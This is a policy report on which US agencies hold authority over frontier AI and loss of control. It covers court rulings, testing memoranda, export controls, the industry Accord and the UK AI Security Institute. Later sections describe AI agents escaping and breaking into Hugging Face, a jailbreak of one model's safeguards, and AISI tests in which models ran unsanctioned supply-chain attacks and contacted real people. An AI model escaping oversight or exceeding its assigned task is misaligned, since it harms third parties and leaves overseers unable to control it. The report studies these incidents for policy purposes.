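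In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that applied the Gun Control Act of 1968 to kits for assembling guns at home. The kits were new, but the Act already covered weapons that people could readily convert to fire. So the justices do not object to applying an old law to a new technology when its wording covers it, but it is hard to find existing wording that covers an escaping AI agent.

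The other decision, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, came in February 2026 and concerned IEEPA itself. The Court held by six votes to three that the president's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) describes how the justices divided. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on the major questions doctrine, Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and the three dissenters thought the tariffs were lawful. So there is no majority for applying the doctrine to emergency powers. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the dissent, had argued in a 2025 case that the doctrine does not apply to national security or foreign policy.

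The tariff ruling probably helps the government if it uses IEEPA to cut off an AI's payments to a foreign server company. The Court accepted that the law covers "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", so such an order would be close to its ordinary use. The ruling probably hurts the government if it uses IEEPA to license training runs inside the United States. That order would look much more like the tariffs, and Chief Justice Roberts found it "telling" that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA during its first 48 years.

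Criminal law is stricter still, because judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The Ninth Circuit relied on this rule partly because a broad reading of the CFAA might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The judges stressed that their decision was narrow and expected the law to change with the technology. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as negligence law.

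### The case that existing powers go further

Some lawyers think critics give up on current law too easily. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues surveyed more than a dozen existing powers for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, and found several that officials could use immediately or after writing new regulations.

Purchasing may be the most practical of the government's existing powers over AI. The president can set conditions for federal contracts if the conditions have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing, and courts have applied this test leniently. Since federal agencies now buy ChatGPT, he could require OpenAI to report model escapes and admit outside inspectors to keep selling to them. Bullock and colleagues think he could even bar contractors from dealing with AI companies that refuse similar terms, though they call this novel and aggressive.

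The FTC has also done a lot with its short statute. It has sued companies over poor data security, and most of the cases ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits. In several cases it made companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data. It can also demand confidential information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies and give the participants a defense against antitrust suits. AI developers could use such an agreement to pause or slow their training together, which they might otherwise fear to discuss. This kind of agreement would be a useful addition to the September Accord.

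A president could use these substantial powers without waiting for Congress. But Bullock and colleagues asked whether existing law could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, and their short answer was "no". Their main examples of danger were terrorists seeking weapons, personalized disinformation and cyberattacks, all of which involve a person with bad intentions. To be thorough, they included some powers that they thought officials were unlikely to use. Most importantly for responsibility, the powers they list are largely optional, as the fate of Biden's reporting rule shows.

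The other major survey, by Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues for the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, offers more than 80 recommendations for the White House and for regulators of labor, education, housing and finance. Its best argument is that these regulators already understand the places where AI can hurt people. A banking regulator knows what a bad lending decision looks like, whether or not a model made it. The survey is much weaker on loss of control, because it concentrates on AI deployed in those fields. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues also finished it just before *Loper Bright*, did not assess how each proposal would fare in court, and still wanted Congress to pass new laws.

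They also found that agencies had barely examined their authority over AI. In 2020 the White House told agencies to identify that authority, but only the Department of Health and Human Services appears to have answered in detail.

Stretching old laws has drawbacks even where judges allow it. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy, with the help of an ever wider definition of national defense. Someone who worries about AI might accept stretching a law in an emergency, but it is harder to defend as the normal way to govern an industry, because companies could not tell in advance what the law required.

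If a president were willing to try everything on the day the engineers found the rental charge, the FBI could open an investigation. The Commerce Department could demand the company's records, provided section 705 was in force that month. The president could also declare an emergency and block payments to the foreign provider. But to make the company stop running the same agent in the United States, he would have to rely on the power to allocate chips or on the 1934 radio law, and the company would have a good chance of winning in court.

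## How did the 2024 memorandum and 2025 Action Plan divide the work?

Congress has given no agency the job of preventing loss of control, but two administrations have used White House documents to divide up the testing of AI models. President Biden did this in a national security memorandum in October 2024, and President Trump's advisers did it in America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Both documents are fairly clear about who should check whether a model could help someone carry out a nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber attack. The memorandum also assigns one body to test how models behave on their own, a task the Action Plan does not give to anyone.

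### The 2023 order

The memorandum grew out of Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came closer to naming loss of control than either later document. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) defines a class of powerful models by the serious dangers they could pose, and one of its three examples is a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the safety reports required from developers had to include any results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". This put a duty on companies, but a weak one, because a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report.

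That duty ended when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The 2024 memorandum stayed in force, but it gave instructions only to agencies.

### Who had to test for what

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, set up two layers of voluntary testing. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, would lead the unclassified tests and act as the government's main contact with developers. Agencies with secret knowledge of particular weapons would run the classified tests.

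- Cyber: The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to develop quick classified tests of how far a misused model could speed up hacking operations.
- Nuclear and radiological: The Energy Department had the same 120 days to seek to develop its own tests, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It had to finish its first evaluations of a frontier model by April 22. By July 21, and every year after that, it had to tell the president whether the results called for corrective action.
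- Chemical and biological: The Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI had until May 22 to agree on a plan for classified tests. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results, and the Energy Department would set up a pilot project to provide facilities by July 21.

Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, also had a continuing job of applying CAISI's guidance to critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

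The nuclear assignment was the most complete. A single department was in charge, already had the experts and classified data, and had to report every year on its findings and whether its methods were adequate.

### Where the memorandum mentions autonomy

The memorandum's instructions on testing mention autonomous behavior twice. In section 3.3(c), Biden told the Commerce Department to build a lasting ability, through CAISI, to test models before release for several risks, including "system autonomy". He set no deadline for this and did not define the term.

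Section 3.3(e)(i) gave CAISI 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to cover whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". They depended on companies agreeing to take part.

This was a real assignment, and the point about models that build other models was farsighted for 2024. However, both questions cover only what models can do and leave out what they tend to do. Tests before release would also have missed the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

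Autonomy also lacked the second layer of testing. A specialist agency would work alongside CAISI on each of the weapons risks, but CAISI would work alone on autonomy. Biden told CAISI to write guidance for developers, also by April 22. The topics he listed included measuring a model's usefulness for biological weapons and preventing its use for harassment, but not autonomy, though CAISI was free to add it.

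Biden's 2024 memorandum warns that harm "could occur even without malicious intent", and its definition of AI safety includes the "unintended behavior of AI models". But very little of this concern about accidents appears in the tasks it assigns.

There is a good reason to give autonomy testing to CAISI rather than to an agency like the Energy Department. The Energy Department leads on nuclear risk because it holds secret weapons data, whereas testing autonomy mostly takes skill in machine learning, which CAISI needs for all its work anyway. CAISI also had to summarize its safety findings for the president every year, which would have covered anything it learned about autonomy. But it had no instructions for what to do if a model behaved dangerously inside a company. If it found a model that could seriously harm public safety, it could send recommendations to the developer, but the developer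 could ignore them.

The memorandum also created no rights enforceable in court, so nobody could have sued CAISI for missing its April deadline. It therefore fails the first of the five tests, which requires a legal duty, imposed by Congress, to watch the risk.

### What the agencies did

All of these testing deadlines fell after Biden left office. The clearest sign that agencies acted on the memorandum is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI set up on November 20, 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents the taskforce as a way of putting the memorandum's approach into practice. CAISI chairs it, and the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.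 Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories also joined, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

TRAINS outlasted the change of president, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies. Its members jointly develop test methods and carry out risk assessments. The taskforce's listed subjects are nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Autonomy could come under "and more", but no founding agency joined as the specialist on it.

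It is harder to find out whether the agencies ran the tests. Much of the NSA's and the Energy Department's work was classified from the start. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the agreements whether CAISI tested two models for autonomous behavior by April 22.

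In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present name and a new list of duties. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list no longer included system autonomy. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, and since the Hugging Face breach it would be hard to deny that agents breaking out is a demonstrable risk. But the list did not require CAISI to test for it.

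### The Action Plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, 2025, under the names of Michael Kratsios; David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The Plan has less force than the memorandum, in which Biden ordered agencies to act by set dates. Its action items are headed "Recommended Policy Actions", and those on testing, control research and incident response have no deadlines. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the Plan's goals as nonbinding. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on testing frontier models but cautioned that the Plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did.

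In that section, the writers put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, has the list of risks: cyberattacks, the development of "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives" weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. Loss of control is not on it. (On paper the Plan also gave CAISI the lead on nuclear testing, which the memorandum, still in force at the time, had reserved for the Energy Department. The Energy Department presumably remained the one with the nuclear experts.)

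The 2025 Action Plan also asks CAISI to look for backdoors and "other malicious behavior" in AI systems made by America's adversaries. Some of the same methods would probably help find hidden misbehavior in American models, but the Plan does not ask for that.

The Plan handles research better than Biden's memorandum, which told eight departments and agencies to prioritize work on AI safety but put none of them in charge. The Plan chooses the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to lead a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), AI control, and resistance to attack. The Plan says that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and raises the concern that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense. Such research could help prevent loss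 of control whatever the motive for it. But DARPA funds research and would have no reason to know what a company's AI agents had recently done.

Incident response went to NIST and CISA. NIST, including CAISI, would work with industry on standards and technical tools for response teams. CISA's existing instructions for cyber incidents would get new material on AI, including a requirement that federal security officers consult CAISI and other officials where appropriate. The stated aim was to limit the damage to "critical services or infrastructure" if AI systems fail. That aim fits a breakdown in a hospital's scheduling software much better than it fits an AI agent working effectively on someone else's server, although the first steps, such as isolating machines and replacing stolen passwords, would be similar.

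The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, found "seeming nods to AI safety" in the Plan's sections on interpretability, control and evaluation, and in a line in its introduction about the need to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". That line is broad enough to include loss of control, but none of the Plan's recommendations on evaluation, control research or incident response assigns an agency to monitor for it.

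### The two documents side by side

| Risk | 2024 memorandum | 2025 Action Plan | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department: classified and unclassified tests | CAISI leads evaluations, with expert agencies | No, testing is voluntary |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI: unclassified tests; Energy Department and Homeland Security: work toward classified tests | CAISI leads evaluations, with expert agencies | No, testing is voluntary |
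| Cyberattacks | CAISI: unclassified tests; NSA: classified tests | CAISI leads evaluations, with expert agencies | No, testing is voluntary |
| Autonomous malicious behavior; automated building of dangerous models | CAISI: tests of at least two models | Nobody named | No, testing is voluntary |
| Unpredictable model behavior | Eight agencies: safety research, with no leader | DARPA leads research on interpretability and control | No, this is government research |
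| AI failures in critical services | CISA: applies CAISI's guidance | NIST and CAISI: standards; CISA: response instructions | No, standards and guidance only |

Each of the weapons risks is assigned to at least one body whose expertise in the subject does not depend on AI. Energy Department scientists, for example, understood nuclear weapons long before anyone asked them to test AI models. No federal agency had comparable experience with software that acts against its makers' wishes, so the 2024 memorandum gave that task to CAISI, and the 2025 Action Plan did not assign it to anyone.

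The weapons tests do cover some of the danger, since the NSA was supposed to measure the skills an agent needs to escape by hacking. But they would not have caught the agent in the earlier scenario, because it rented its servers instead of hacking.

### What is still in force

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump had put nothing comparable in place of the rules that protected civil liberties when the government used AI for national security. CAISI's written assignment to test for autonomy ended at the same time.

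NSPM-11 is mainly about AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves, and it is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary. Trump did tell agencies to prioritize research on controllability, which he defined as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". He also told them to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but the public text never uses the term again. The term may matter more in the classified annex, which Trump promised within 90 days.

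Three days earlier, he had signed the executive order on frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has the NSA's director decide which models are powerful enough for special government attention, based only on how good they are at cyber operations. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at hiding its actions from its developer would not qualify.

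## Who has decided on frontier AI in 2026?

In his June order, President Trump gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models need special attention. But a few senior officials at the White House and the Commerce Department made the year's most important decisions about particular models, mostly in private talks with the companies. They worried about hackers getting hold of the models, and until September their public decisions barely addressed what a model might do by itself.

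### The reaction to Mythos

In April, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared hackers could use it against critical infrastructure. Trump had set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

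The Commerce Department, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Officials were also considering a working group to oversee tests before release. In a statement published in Hardin's *White House working group on AI* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, took this as an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". Self-regulation was nevertheless the official policy less than five months later.

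### An order dropped, then signed

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that staff called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, called the president that morning to argue against the order, reportedly because he feared that its voluntary review would become a licensing system. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

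Both the industry and the administration were divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the review, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Semafor reported that officials at the National Economic Council and some of the vice president's staff were more receptive to the objections. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies wanted to go further and make testing mandatory.

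Trump signed a revised order on June 2 without a ceremony (Fortune (2026)). The final order let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft. Under the White House text, Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design the testing process and only had to consult Commerce, which houses CAISI. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Gizmodo.

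On paper, Commerce had lost authority to the NSA and the Treasury. But it still controlled exports, and it used that power ten days later.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defense. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

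The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround, which Amazon and five other companies found, gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger version.

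Anthropic disputes this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 found several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them, and that every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the Commerce Secretary had treated as inadequate. The Commerce Department has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

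Lutnick's legal grounds were new. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

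An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what the statute covers, and the customer seems to have a serious argument. But on June 26 Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, and he lifted the remaining controls four days later, so the courts may never rule on that argument.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other department had to approve such a letter. He denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" and said that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models. Still, one Cabinet secretary had taken a widely used AI model off the market within hours.

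The letter is the closest any federal official has come to using a stop order on a frontier model, but it would work only partly against a runaway agent. It covered foreign employees, so it could disrupt work inside a company, but it could not have stopped a team made up entirely of Americans.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI avoided a similar letter by agreeing to delay the public release of its next model, GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices, one in charge of cyber policy and the other of science and technology policy, asked the company to offer the model only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also called Sam Altman and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 publicly until government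 agencies approved, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI first gave 20 partners access to the model, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz (2026)). CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model publicly on July 9.

Officials disagreed about whether they had approved anything. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. About a week later, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

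The White House official pointed to the June order, which is narrower than he implied. Trump wrote that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a mandatory license, but he did not forbid officials to use other laws. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary route. A company that had just watched Anthropic switch off its best models would probably treat a request from the same officials as an order. (Some bills in Congress would make approval before release an explicit legal requirement.)

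The review had very little to do with loss of control. The government wanted to be sure that OpenAI's safeguards would keep the model's abilities from people who might misuse them. Nobody had assigned the testers to check what OpenAI's own agents were doing in the meantime. The agents that broke into Hugging Face within days of the launch ran on two models, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version that CAISI had just finished testing.

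### A framework that nobody published

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in early August, close to the 60-day deadline, and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. They had no plans to make it public, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Trump's June order had classified the testing process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government was not obliged to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

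People who attended the meetings described some of the framework's terms. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Smaller developers were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

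The government has decent reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test and a foreign government could learn what American officials fear. The reasons for keeping the definitions and procedures secret are less clear. The Next Web argues that the hidden thresholds and the 30-day preview together form a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge.

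One reported term bears on loss of control. During the 30-day review, the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit its own employees' use. Fortune (2026) noted that this seems to restrict internal deployment, which earlier proposals often left out. The restriction would be useful, but it would last a month at most and start only when a company chose to submit a finished model. It would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not plan to release that model.

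### The September order and the Accord

On September 29, Trump told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The name change did not make any agency responsible for the technology, but the definition could matter if Congress later uses it to decide which systems a law covers.

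The Accord that six companies signed the same day has more substance. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
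2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This addresses the problem more directly than the June order did, because it names alignment and starts at training rather than release. The second layer might well have helped at OpenAI in June, when staff investigated an alarm and let the run continue.

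The auditor reports only to the company's board. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and gives no official the power to enforce the promises. A company that breaks them faces no penalty. Companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft, have not made these promises.

The signatories did agree that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations, and said they would follow the measures regardless. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

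### The SI Force

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, who took over the Pentagon's research office in 2025; Scott Kupor, who took over the federal personnel office that year; and Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman.

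Congress did not create the Force, and the administration does not appear to have published a legal basis for it. A president can order his own officials to meet and coordinate without a statute, but such an order gives the Force no new authority over companies.

On December 3, the White House published dates for the Accord's promises (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

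The dates are an improvement on the Accord, which had none, but they are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor in December without having settled the standards that the auditor will check, and the audit has no completion date. Because companies write their own internal standards, a cautious developer and a careless one could both meet the January deadline.

The SI Force is not a responsible body under the five tests. Congress has not given it a duty to watch for misaligned AI, so Trump could reassign or dissolve it. It has no right of its own to enter a company or read an audit. The FTC's chairman sits on the task force, but the power to demand information from companies belongs to the commission.

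The Force cannot order a developer to stop, either. The Commerce Secretary, who is neither its chair nor a vice chair, stopped a release in June. There is also no public sign that the Force would take command if an agent escaped. It does better on accountability, where it deserves partial credit, because Clayton is an identifiable official in a post that requires Senate confirmation, and a congressional committee could subpoena him. But Congress never gave him this duty, so its members could hardly accuse him of neglecting it.

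### Speed against accountability

The administration can fairly claim quick results from its approach. Within three weeks of the June letter, Anthropic had built a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and its models were back on sale. About eleven weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when Congress had passed nothing, six leading companies accepted outside audits.

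Cooperation is also easier to adjust than a statute. A law written in May, when attention was on Mythos, would probably have dealt with hacking and left out alignment, which the companies included in September. Formal review also has drawbacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, note that developers released six models in a recent three-month period, and doubt that CAISI could keep up. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

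Critics say that nobody can predict or contest decisions made this way. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) criticizes "vibe policymaking", in which the government restricts one model and leaves similar abilities available in others without saying why. Bailey wants rules on who decides, what evidence they need, what notice they must give and what chance there is to appeal. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to officials making major policy through private letters to single companies.

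Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on May 26 that a government without a settled process would overreach in a crisis. The letter to Anthropic came 17 days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that Congress sets in law. The company had a grievance, but it was asking for a power that officials could use against it again.

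Informal control can also end suddenly. When Lutnick readmitted some users to Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Trump could revoke the June order just as quickly, and any company could leave the Accord.

The administration's case for cooperation is fairly good when the risk is misuse of a model that a company wants to sell, because the company needs the government's goodwill and officials know the product is coming. Cooperation is harder to rely on for loss of control, which may start in a model the company has no plans to sell, and which the company may be slow to notice or reluctant to report. Officials would need to act quickly, but they can do so only if they know there is a problem. In July they had frequent contact with OpenAI about GPT-5.6, and there is no public sign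 that they knew OpenAI's agents were loose.

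## What would a responsible agency have to be able to do?

Federal officials had no inspector who could read OpenAI's logs and no law that made the company report its first alarm. They would have needed one or the other to know in July that OpenAI's agents were loose. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argued that the government needs to notice AI risks early, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. It called for officials to have a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing ready in case voluntary arrangements failed.

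The five tests of responsibility go further, because they require the powers to exist before anything fails. An agency that met them would have to be able to do six jobs. One is testing for sabotage, which here means an AI system secretly doing a task badly or undermining the people who check it.

| Job | Staff | Access | Computing | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for autonomy, self-replication and sabotage | Machine-learning and security researchers | Models before and after release, with safeguards on and off | Isolated networks and capacity for thousands of runs | Right to test any frontier model, released or not |
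| Inspect internal deployments | Inspectors who can read code and logs | Agents' permissions, alarms and transcripts | Tools for searching transcripts | Right of entry and subpoena |
| Receive and check incident reports | Duty officers and investigators | Original logs and the staff who handled the alarm | A secure reporting system | Reporting deadlines, fines and whistleblower protection |
| Track large computing capacity | Data-center engineers | Records of chips, power use and large rentals | A database | Reporting duty on owners and cloud companies |
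| Keep secrets | Security specialists | Only what each case needs | Networks cut off from the internet | Penalties for leaks |
| Order a pause and verify it | Lawyers and engineers | Running jobs, network traffic and power meters | Little of its own | Stop orders, with fast court review |

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain has the nearest working example. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models before and after release. It also studies whether models can copy themselves and evade control, and whether people could keep control of a somewhat misaligned model. AISI has £66 million a year (about $88 million), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. CAISI has only a fraction of that money. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils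 Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say over how many years.

Companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a minister saying that AISI was one of a handful of organizations that had both Mythos and Fable before their release. But AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI, however, says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Either way, a company could withdraw that access. The Labour politician Anneliese Dodds has asked ministers whether the voluntary approach needs review, since AISI's testing did not stop the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images (Westminster Brief).

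### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI has tested what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do and what it tends to do. The capability test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI's earlier networks contained a weakness for models to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

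The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started on a connected machine with no login credentials for the network. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator account and received no other guidance. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

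GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. The median cost of a success fell from $429 to $168, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

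The conditions favored the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A badly configured router also let the models reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines. So the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended bank. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, which is good evidence of a large jump in skill within a few months.

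The second test concerned propensity. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise in an environment simulated by other AI models. In nearly three in ten simulations, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs depend on. It invented identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It behaved this way more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, notes that the model touched no real systems.

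AISI had good reason to simulate the whole internet. Its *Incident Report* discloses that in late July, agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organizations after it gave them open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Willison quotes the technical report's count of 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of a real project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. A federal testing office could easily cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent, so it would need containment at least as good as what it demands of companies.

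### What tests can and cannot show

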